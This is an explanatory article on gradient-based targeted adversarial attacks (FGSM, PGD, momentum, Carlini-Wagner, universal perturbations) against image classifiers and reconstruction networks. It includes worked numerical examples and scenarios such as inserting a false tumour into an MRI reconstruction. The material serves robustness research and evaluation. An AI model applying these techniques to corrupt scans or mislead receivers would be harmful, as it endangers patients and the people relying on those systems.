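# Gradient-Based Targeted Adversarial Attacks and How Well They Work on Image Reconstructions

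## What is a targeted attack, and what is an image reconstruction?

A targeted adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a neural network's input that makes the network produce a specific wrong output the attacker chose in advance. An image reconstruction is a picture that a network produces from limited information about the original: a compressed code, a received signal, or an incomplete set of scanner measurements. The vocabulary of these attacks comes from work on classifiers, which output a label rather than a picture. Researchers developed most of the attacks against classifiers and later applied them to reconstructions.

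### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one, usually from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). From this list it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class it knows. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the softmax output as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where x is the image and Z(x) its logits.

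Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a photograph the logits 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "ostrich". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%, so the classifier predicts "cat".

A loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits a given label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. In the example, the loss is 0.35 for "cat" and 3.35 for "ostrich". Targeted attacks depend on the fact that the same image on the same network has a different loss for each label.

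During training, an algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly, and adjusts the weights accordingly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list with one entry for each pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening that pixel slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that brightening it would lower the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that backpropagation, the standard training routine, computes this list efficiently.

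A targeted attack changes an image's pixels to lower the classifier's loss for a label the attacker chose, such as "ostrich". If the attacker only wants the image to no longer be classified as "cat", the attack is untargeted and raises the loss for "cat" instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does either in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

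Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image x and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier output a label l of their choosing, while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. Because they chose the label, this first attack was targeted. One of their figures shows a handful of unrelated, randomly selected pictures, all of which the network classifies as "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see. A better-known picture, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints from Goodfellow and colleagues, shows a panda that a network labels a gibbon.

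An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network makes a mistake on it, although a person would still read it correctly. The unaltered image is the clean input, and the difference between the two is the perturbation. The definition includes the person's reading because some alterations change the correct answer. If someone pastes an ostrich over the cat in a photo, for example, a network that answers "ostrich" is right.

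Researchers cannot ask a person about every candidate image, so they cap the size of the perturbation instead. This cap is the perturbation budget, written ε. Two ways of measuring size are common in work on images:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under a budget of ε, every pixel may move by up to ε, and there is no limit on how many pixels move.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root.

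The L∞ and L2 norms can disagree about which of two changes to an image is larger. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, follow common practice in setting an L∞ budget of 16/255, about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. An attack that uses the whole budget on every one of the 150,528 values in such an image has an L∞ size of 0.06 and an L2 size of about 24. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms, so it is much larger than the attack by L∞ but much smaller by L2. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance of this kind measures human perception perfectly, so a budget is a convention, and a stated ε does not guarantee that nobody will notice the change.

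### What the attacker knows

To compute a gradient, the attacker needs the network's structure and weights. An attack that uses them is a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It also gives the main reason for studying such attacks, which is that they test a system against the worst case. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls them unrealistic against most deployed systems because the owners guard the parameters closely.

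An attacker who cannot see inside a network can still use a transfer attack. He computes the adversarial example on a substitute network, called the surrogate, and then feeds it to the network he wants to fool. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a fair share of their examples also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different images.

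*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), like many other papers, calls the network under attack the "target model", whether or not the attack is targeted.

### Targeted and untargeted goals

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces the output the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) defines both as a search for the image x* closest to the clean image x that meets a condition on the output. For a classifier f, the untargeted condition is f(x*) ≠ f(x), and the targeted condition is f(x*) = y_t, where y_t is the chosen label. With a thousand classes, 999 labels satisfy the untargeted condition and only one satisfies the targeted condition.

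A targeted attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows how the target label was chosen. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. In the average case, the target is a random wrong class. In the best case, they attack every wrong class and report the easiest, and in the worst case they report the hardest. The best case is close to an untargeted attack, which they describe as a quicker and often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the result closest to the original image.

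### Networks that output pictures

An autoencoder consists of two networks in a row. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and the decoder turns the latent vector back into an image. The networks are trained to make the output resemble the input. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and the networks that Kos and colleagues attacked compressed each one into 50 numbers.

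Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors, typically a mean and a spread for each number in the vector, and the decoder works from a sample of that distribution. The training objective combines the reconstruction error, which grows as the output departs from the input, with a penalty on distributions that are far from a simple standard one, usually a bell curve centred on zero. Because of that penalty, the decoder should also be able to turn a random latent vector into a plausible picture.

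In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives both generated and real images and estimates which are real. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, and a GAN need not involve adversarial examples.

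A VAE-GAN adds a discriminator to the VAE's encoder and decoder during training. The decoder learns from the discriminator's response to its images, whereas a plain VAE compares output and input pixel by pixel. This usually makes reconstructions sharper.

### Three things "attacking a reconstruction" can mean

In the most literal case, the reconstructed image itself must show what the attacker chose. Kos and colleagues imagine a sender and a receiver who each have a copy of the same VAE and exchange latent vectors to save bandwidth. The sender encodes what looks like a picture of a kitten, but the receiver's decoder produces a request to pay money into the attacker's account. The attacker needs a viewer to judge that the output matches a whole target picture, or at least that it passes for a picture of the chosen kind.

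Sometimes a classifier reads the reconstruction instead of a person, and the attacker wants it to output a chosen label. Kos and colleagues mention a surveillance system that compresses its video before other software analyses it. An attacker of such a system cares about the final label, so the reconstruction may look normal. This goal is narrower than producing a whole chosen picture, since only one label out of ten or a thousand has to come out right. However, the perturbation must survive encoding and decoding, and a step that discards most of the numbers in an image may also discard the perturbation.

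The remaining case is medical scanning. An MRI scanner records measurements, and software computes a picture from them. Taking fewer measurements shortens the examination, and a trained network can fill in what is missing. The clean input here is the set of measurements, which the attacker perturbs so that the rebuilt scan is correct except for one chosen detail, such as a small spot that a doctor could mistake for a tumour. The attack fails if the whole scan is wrong, because somebody would repeat the scan.

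These goals differ enough that success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A reconstruction can fool a classifier without fooling a person, or the reverse.

NIST lists "data reconstruction" among attacks on privacy, where the attacker tries to recover a model's training data. This use of the word is unrelated to the three cases above, which don't involve stealing data.

### How to count a success

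The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attack's goal, so it depends on that goal. Wang and colleagues use the untargeted version, the share of adversarial examples that the attacked classifier gets wrong. Kos and colleagues define two rates for reconstructions. The first is the share that belong to any class other than the true one, and the second is the share that belong to the chosen class. They leave out images that already belonged to the chosen class before the attack. The second rate can never exceed the first.

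An attack's untargeted success rate can be much higher than its targeted success rate. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 images of handwritten digits, none of them a zero, and an attacker wants it to label every one "0". After the attack, the classifier still labels 5 correctly, labels 10 as "0", and gives the other 85 some other wrong digit. The untargeted success rate is 95%, because 95 images are mislabeled, but the targeted rate is 10%, because only 10 are labeled "0".

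The 10% targeted success rate is about what chance would produce. If the 95 errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, between 10 and 11 images would have been classified as zero. The attack causes an error almost every time but shows no sign of controlling which digit the classifier picks. With a thousand classes, an even spread would put only about 0.1 images in the target class, so 10 hits out of 100 would be real evidence of targeting.

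Rates can also differ because they use different denominators. Gu and colleagues define the "fooling rate" of a transfer attack in two ways. In their list of terms it is the percentage of images that the attacked model misclassifies, but in their formula it is, of the examples that fooled the surrogate, the percentage that also fool the attacked model. If 80 of 100 examples fool the surrogate, and 40 of those but none of the other 20 fool the attacked model, the rate is 40% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

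For images, researchers also measure how similar two images are. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is computed from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE), in decibels, and a higher PSNR means the images are more alike. If every pixel changes by 16/255, the PSNR is 24 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window. For a pair of windows with mean brightnesses μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, it is

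SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)),

where c and d are small constants that keep the division stable. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Because the covariance enters the formula, SSIM responds to lost edges and texture more than to an even shift in brightness.

Both measures compare two images, and what a score means depends on which two. A high score between the clean and adversarial inputs means that the perturbation is small. A low score between their reconstructions means that the attack damaged the output, which is an untargeted success. Only a high score between the adversarial reconstruction and the attacker's target image is evidence of a targeted success, and even that score is unreliable when the attack changes only a small detail. Suppose an attack brightens a 10 × 10 patch of a 320 × 320 pixel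 scan by half the full intensity range. The PSNR against the true scan is still about 36 dB, the same as if every pixel had shifted by a barely visible 4/255. A false tumour of that size would barely affect the score, so a test of such an attack has to examine the patch itself.

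## How do gradient-sign and projected gradient methods work, and why do they need a clean input?

FGSM and PGD both treat a network's loss as approximately linear near a given image, so the gradient at that image predicts how a small change to the pixels will affect the loss. FGSM takes a single step using this gradient, while PGD takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Both need a specific clean input to work from, so an attacker who has the network but not the input cannot run either as designed.

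### One step along the sign of the gradient

Let J(x, y) be the loss of image x for label y, and let g be its gradient, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. If an attacker adds a small perturbation η, the linear approximation of the new loss is

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

To raise the loss as much as possible, he has to make the sum of the products as large as possible. An L∞ budget allows each ηᵢ any value from −ε to ε, whatever happens to the other pixels, so he can solve the problem one pixel at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The best perturbation is therefore

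η = ε · sign(g),

where "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It costs one pass of backpropagation. They wanted a cheap method because they planned to train networks on adversarial examples to make them more resistant, and the optimisation that Szegedy and colleagues had used was too slow for that.

Changes too small to see can add up to a large effect because an image has so many values. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of these values. If there are n values and the weights have an average size of m, the best perturbation that changes each value by at most ε shifts the score by εmn. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with weights of equal size, the best perturbation moves the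 score about 388 times as far as a typical random pattern of +ε and −ε.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM's perturbation does at least as much damage as any other within the budget. For a deep network, this holds only to the extent that the linear approximation is accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the method to work on them, and that this near-linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. In the paper's tests, the straight path from a clean image to the FGSM version crossed many such regions, typically more than a path in a random direction.

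However, Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changed almost linearly along straight paths from clean images to adversarial ones (the correlation was above 0.9), for the first 1,000 test images of two standard datasets. Both results can be right, since neighbouring regions may have similar slopes. The comparison is loose, though, because Carlini and Wagner used adversarial examples from their own attack, not from FGSM. An attacker only needs most of the gradient signs at the clean image to stay correct over the whole step, which doesn't require exact linearity.

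### The untargeted and targeted forms

The formula above raises the loss of whatever label the attacker puts into it. For an untargeted attack he uses the true label y:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

For a targeted attack he uses the chosen label y_t and subtracts the step:

x* = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, y_t)).

To turn an untargeted attack into a targeted one, the attacker has to change both the label in the loss and the sign of the step. Subtracting the step but keeping the true label raises the network's confidence in the correct answer, while using the target label but still adding the step moves the network away from the target.

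The two forms push the logits in different directions. In the earlier example, a classifier gave a photograph probabilities of 71% for "cat", 26% for "dog" and 3.5% for "ostrich". With cross-entropy, raising the loss for "cat" pushes the dog logit up with a weight of 0.26 and the ostrich logit up with a weight of 0.035, so the image tends to drift towards "dog". Lowering the loss for "ostrich" pushes the ostrich logit up with a weight of 0.96 and the other two down.

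The well-known panda example comes from an untargeted attack, so the attacker did not choose the wrong label. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) recounts how a perturbation with an ε of 0.007 changed the network's prediction from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

If the budget is an L2 distance, the best step is the gradient scaled to length ε: η = ε · g/‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the length of the gradient. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) calls this the fast gradient method, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as "Fast Gradient L2".

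### An example with three pixels

Suppose an image has three pixels, with values (0.20, 0.50, 0.98). The gradient of the target label's loss at this image is (0.03, −0.4, −0.001), and the budget is ε = 0.05.

The signs of the gradient are (+, −, −). A targeted attack subtracts 0.05 times each sign, so the first pixel goes down by 0.05 and the other two go up by 0.05. This gives (0.15, 0.55, 1.03). A pixel cannot be brighter than 1, so the attacker clips the third value to 1, giving (0.15, 0.55, 1.00).

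The linear approximation predicts that the target's loss falls by 0.0215, with the second pixel accounting for about 93% of that. The third pixel's gradient is 400 times smaller, yet FGSM assigns it the same size step because taking the sign discards the size of each entry. Under an L∞ budget, changing the third pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. An L2 step of the same nominal size, 0.05, would give roughly (0.196, 0.550, 0.980), with almost all of the change in the second pixel.

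### Many small steps

A gradient describes the loss near the point where the attacker computes it, and a full step of ε may go beyond the range in which it is accurate. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeat the step with a smaller size α and compute the gradient afresh each time. Their basic iterative method starts at the clean image, x₀ = x, and continues with

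xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))).

Clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its clean value and within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues used whole-number brightnesses from 0 to 255 and moved each pixel by 1 per step. They took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 20 steps when ε is 16. That is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its permitted range with a few steps to spare.

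They also made a targeted version of the method, which uses the chosen label in the loss and puts a minus sign before α. As the target, they used the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the clean image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, whereas targeting the least likely class produces errors such as mistaking a dog for an airplane.

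Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the same procedure into the language of optimisation. For each clean image x they define a set S of allowed perturbations. The attack looks for the perturbation in S that gives the highest loss, and each step has the form

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))),

where Π is the projection onto x + S, meaning that it replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside. For an L∞ budget, projection is the same as clipping every pixel separately. For an L2 budget, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. The word "descent" in the name is confusing when the loss is supposed to rise. Mądry and colleagues explain that the untargeted attack is descent on the negative of the loss. A targeted attack really does descend, since it lowers the loss of the chosen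 label.

The table applies three targeted PGD steps of 0.02 to the three-pixel image. It starts at the clean image and holds the gradient signs fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. An arrow marks each value the projection changes.

| | Pixel 1 (allowed: 0.15 to 0.25) | Pixel 2 (allowed: 0.45 to 0.55) | Pixel 3 (allowed: 0.93 to 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Step 1 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
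| Step 2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 1.02 → 1.00 |
| Step 3 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 1.02 → 1.00 |

The third pixel reaches the brightness limit at the second step. The other two reach the budget at the third step, since three steps of 0.02 would move them 0.06 from their clean values.

The final image is the same as FGSM's because the gradient signs never changed. All of PGD's advantage comes from recomputing the gradient. If the sign for the first pixel had flipped after step 2, step 3 would have raised that pixel back to 0.18, while FGSM would have left it at 0.15.

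Taking more steps also changes the kind of perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM adds noise of size ε everywhere, which makes the picture unrecognisable even to people when ε is large, while the iterative methods make finer changes that leave it recognisable. Finer changes may be more fragile. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), when Kurakin and colleagues printed their images and photographed the prints, FGSM's perturbations survived best and those of the least-likely-class method survived worst. This could matter for reconstructions too, since an autoencoder also discards detail, though not in the same way as a printer and camera.

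### The random start

Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point in the permitted set instead of at the clean image. The loss can have many local maxima, points where every small change lowers the loss even though a higher value exists elsewhere. Running PGD from several random starts makes it more likely that at least one run avoids a poor local maximum.

To test how much the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The runs ended in many different places, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses were very similar and had no extreme outliers. From this they conjecture that an attack that uses only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does. People often cite the result as a reason to treat PGD as the standard strong attack.

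The evidence is narrower than that use suggests. The experiments used small images and raised the loss of the true label. They did not test whether different starting points also lead to similar losses when the attacker lowers the loss of a chosen label. The paper also acknowledges that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

They observed that some of the perturbations PGD found pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image. The linear approximation predicts that such a perturbation would lower the loss, so FGSM's single step could not have found it.

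The random start also makes the projection necessary. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that an attack which starts at the clean image and takes T steps of size ε/T cannot exceed the budget, so it needs no clipping to enforce ε. In the three-pixel example, three steps of 0.0167 would end 0.05 away, though the third pixel would still need the brightness limit. PGD starts away from the clean image and may use larger steps, so it can exceed the budget.

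A random start also needs more steps. Suppose the attack on the three pixels starts at (0.23, 0.46, 0.95). Three steps of 0.02 take it to (0.17, 0.52, 1.00), which is short of the result in the table. A pixel that starts at one end of its range would need five steps to reach the other.

Papers use these names inconsistently. The basic iterative method is also called I-FGSM, and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) notes that many people treat I-FGSM and PGD as identical even though they start from different points. A result labeled "PGD" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the starting point, the step size and the number of steps.

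### Momentum

Dong and colleagues were mainly interested in transfer attacks. In their account, FGSM "underfits" the surrogate, because the linear approximation fails over a large step, and the iterative method "overfits" it, because it follows every local detail of one network's loss into a poor maximum that other networks don't share. Their remedy is to keep a running total of past gradients and to step along the sign of the total:

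gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y)/‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Dividing by it puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept, and setting μ = 0 gives the ordinary iterative method. For a targeted attack, the loss uses the chosen label and the second formula has a minus sign.

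If a pixel's scaled gradient is 0.3, then −0.1, then 0.2, the ordinary method moves the pixel up, down and up again, leaving it one step above where it began. With momentum (μ = 1), the running totals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, all positive, so the pixel moves up three times. In Dong and colleagues' tests, untargeted examples computed on one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, fooled another, Inception v4, 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% without it.

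Momentum and clipping can interfere with each other. Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping changes the image without the update rule accounting for it, so the next step starts from a point that doesn't match the accumulated gradients. Dong and colleagues largely avoid this problem by starting at the clean image and taking T steps of ε/T, which together never exceed the budget.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

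The methods so far fix the size of the perturbation and push the loss as far as it will go. Carlini and Wagner turn the problem around: they demand the chosen label and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it. Szegedy and colleagues had the same aim in their original attack. In the L2 version, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where δ is the perturbation, c is a positive constant and f measures how far the network is from giving the target label t. Their choice for f uses logits:

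f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the classes other than the target. In the photograph with logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "ostrich", f is 2 − (−1) = 3 when "ostrich" is the target. It falls as the gap between the "ostrich" logit and the highest other logit narrows, and reaches 0 when the two are equal. If κ is 0, f falls no further, and the total can then be reduced only by shrinking the perturbation. If κ is 5, f keeps falling until the "ostrich" logit is 5 above the next highest, which makes the misclassification more confident but requires a larger perturbation.

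The constant c balances the two aims. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that works.

They compared seven versions of f in this way. With random target digits on MNIST, cross-entropy and the logit difference both succeeded every time, but the average L2 size of the perturbation was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit difference. They explain that a single value of c is useful only if the size term and the loss term keep roughly the same relative weight throughout the search, which they don't with cross-entropy.

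To keep pixels valid without clipping, they write the adversarial image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh is always between −1 and 1, every pixel is between 0 and 1 for any w. They also start the search from several random points near the clean image, for the same reason as Mądry and colleagues.

The attack requires far more computation than FGSM. To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per image, compared with one for FGSM. The perturbations can be so small that rounding to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file undoes part of their effect. When that happens, Carlini and Wagner adjust the rounded pixels one at a time until the attack works again.

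Results from Carlini and Wagner's attack are not directly comparable with those from PGD. PGD has a fixed perturbation budget, and its success rate varies. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, mainly the size of the perturbation varies, and Dong and colleagues observe that nothing guarantees it stays below a given ε.

### What the clean input contributes

Every one of these attacks begins with an image x, and the calculation depends on it in several ways.

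The values (0.03, −0.4, −0.001) are the gradient of one network's loss at that image's pixel values (0.20, 0.50, 0.98). In a different photograph, the gradient at the same pixel may have the opposite sign, and the step that helped the attack would then work against it. A perturbation computed for one image sometimes works on another, but the derivations of FGSM and PGD don't guarantee this.

The budget is a maximum distance from the clean image x. In the table, the first pixel had to stay between 0.15 and 0.25 because its clean value was 0.20. Without the clean image, there is no allowed range to project onto. The budget also serves as a rough measure of whether a person would notice the change, so Kurakin and colleagues kept it to at most 16 out of 255 in their later experiments. Changes of that size look like slight noise, if people notice them at all.

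The true label of x is what makes the result an error. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, state this requirement formally. They write f for the classifier and o for an imaginary oracle that always gives the correct label. An altered image x* is a perturbation-based adversarial example if the dataset contains an image x less than ε away from it such that

f(x*) ≠ o(x*) = f(x) = o(x).

In words, the classifier was right about the clean image, the correct label has not changed, and the classifier is now wrong. The untargeted formula raises the loss of the true label, so the attacker needs that label or, if the classifier is right about the clean image, the classifier's prediction. The targeted formula contains only the chosen label, so an attacker can run it without knowing what the image shows. But the attack achieves nothing if the target is "8" and the image already shows an 8.

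These requirements still apply when the attack starts from a random point. Mądry and colleagues draw the starting point from the permitted set around the clean image and project every later point back onto that set. In the three-pixel example, a random start would put the first pixel somewhere between 0.15 and 0.25, and the attacker needs the clean value to compute that range. Carlini and Wagner also pick their random starting points from a ball around the original image.

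An attacker could run the gradient steps from pure noise instead of a clean image, and might well obtain an image that the network labels "ostrich". Kurakin and colleagues mention such inputs, which show that the network can label meaningless images with high confidence. They are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they have no true class. Wang, He and colleagues do produce recognisable images from noise, but they first have to train a generator.

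A clean input is harder to get when it is a transmitted latent vector or a set of scanner measurements. An attacker can often guess or download a photograph, but would have to intercept a particular patient's measurements.

### When the attacker cannot see the input

White-box access gives an attacker a network's weights, but not the data the network is about to process. This difference matters in semantic communication, where an encoder at the transmitter sends a short list of features instead of the full data, and a decoder at the receiver reconstructs the message for another network to interpret. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who adds noise to the radio channel. The attacker knows the weights of every network in the system but cannot predict what the transmitter will send.

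The paper calls FGSM and PGD input-dependent because both require the specific input, whereas an input-agnostic attack has to work without it. The paper also calls FGSM and PGD perturbations "targeted", meaning tailored to the input rather than aimed at a chosen output. Its attacker maximises the expected loss over many possible transmissions. The loss compares the final network's outputs with and without the noise, so the goal is untargeted. A generator network produces the noise, which must stay within a power limit and resemble ordinary channel noise.

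A gradient method can pursue the same kind of objective with sample inputs. The attacker collects inputs similar to the ones he expects, averages their loss gradients at each step and builds a single perturbation for all of them. This minimizes the average loss, because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the separate gradients. Suppose the target-loss gradients at one pixel are 0.03, −0.04 and −0.02 for three sample images. The average is −0.01, so a targeted attack raises the pixel, which helps on two of the images and hurts on the third. Within the same budget, a perturbation built for many inputs can never do better on a given input than the best perturbation for that input alone.

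Another problem is that, with only a few samples, the average may reflect peculiarities that the eventual input doesn't share. How many samples the attacker needs has to be determined by experiment.

### Universal perturbations

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation can change a classifier's answer on most natural images. The algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a collection of images. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm leaves v alone. Otherwise it finds the smallest addition r that changes the label, adds it to v, and projects the total back within the budget. It repeats the pass until v changes the labels of enough of the images. The projection resembles PGD's, except that the permitted set is centered on zero instead of a particular image.

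After that, the attacker only has to add the perturbation to each new image, without computing a gradient or running an optimisation. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) notes that an attacker can do this on the fly to images he has never seen.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with a maximum change of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested them on 50,000 other images. The perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels across six networks. A perturbation computed for one of these networks, GoogLeNet, from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of the labels, compared with 78.9% for the full set. So a small sample is enough for partial success if it comes from the same kind of data. The perturbations also transferred between networks, and one computed for VGG-19 changed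 more than half of the labels on each of the other five.

An attack can produce perturbations that do not depend on the input even when it is not designed to. Gu and colleagues describe a transfer attack that passes the gradient through a trained layer before taking its sign. When the layer was trained on many images, the attack converged to nearly the same perturbation for every input.

A universal perturbation v can be applied without the clean version of the image under attack, but the original method needs clean images of the same kind to compute v. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also covers methods that use no data. In every case, adding v changes each pixel by at most the largest absolute entry of v, so the attack stays within the budget if v does.

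The attacker loses control over which label the model assigns. The percentages above count every change of label, so they are untargeted. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced GoogLeNet's errors, they found that most images ended up with one of a few "dominant" labels, which the researchers had not chosen. An attacker could change the algorithm's condition to require a label of his choice for each image, but the high rates for arbitrary changes don't show that he would succeed as often.

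## Why is a chosen wrong answer harder to produce than any wrong answer?

An untargeted attack succeeds by reaching any wrong class, including the easiest, while a targeted attack has to reach one particular class, which may be much further from the original input. An attacker who has the network's weights and takes many steps usually reaches it anyway. He fails far more often if he takes a single step, computes the perturbation on a different network from the one he attacks, or uses a loss function that guides the search badly.

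### A linear classifier

In a linear classifier, each class i has a weight for every pixel value, and its logit is the weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant: Zᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ. Let y be the true class and t the class the attacker wants. A perturbation δ moves the target's logit relative to the true one by (w_t − w_y) · δ. Under an L∞ budget, the best choice is an FGSM step along the sign of the weight difference, which closes the gap between the two logits by

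ε · ‖w_t − w_y‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁, the L1 norm, again adds up the absolute values of the entries.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 2.0, a similar class has 1.7, and the attacker's target has 0.5. The L1 norm of the weight difference from the true class is 4 for the similar class and 10 for the target. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can raise the similar class by 0.4 relative to the true class, which is more than the gap of 0.3, so an untargeted attack succeeds. The attacker can raise the target by 1.0, because it is more sensitive to pixel changes, but its gap is 1.5, so a targeted attack fails.

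A budget of just over 0.15 would lift the target above the true class, but that may not be enough, because the target also has to beat every other class. In the worst case for the attacker, every pixel change that favours the target also favours the similar class or leaves it unchanged. The table shows the logits in this case as the attacker pushes towards the target with a growing budget. The true class is held at 2.0, since only the differences between logits matter.

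| ε | True class | Similar class | Target | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 | True class |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | Similar class |
| 0.15 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | Similar class |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | Target |

For any budget between 0.075 and 0.20, an attack aimed at the target class produces the similar class instead, so it succeeds only as an untargeted attack.

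Some wrong classes are further away than others in deep networks too, even though these networks are not linear. When Carlini and Wagner ran their smallest-perturbation attack on MNIST digits, the average L2 size of the perturbation was 1.94 for the easiest wrong digit, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest, about three times the size for the easiest. The attack still produced the chosen digit every time, even the hardest one.

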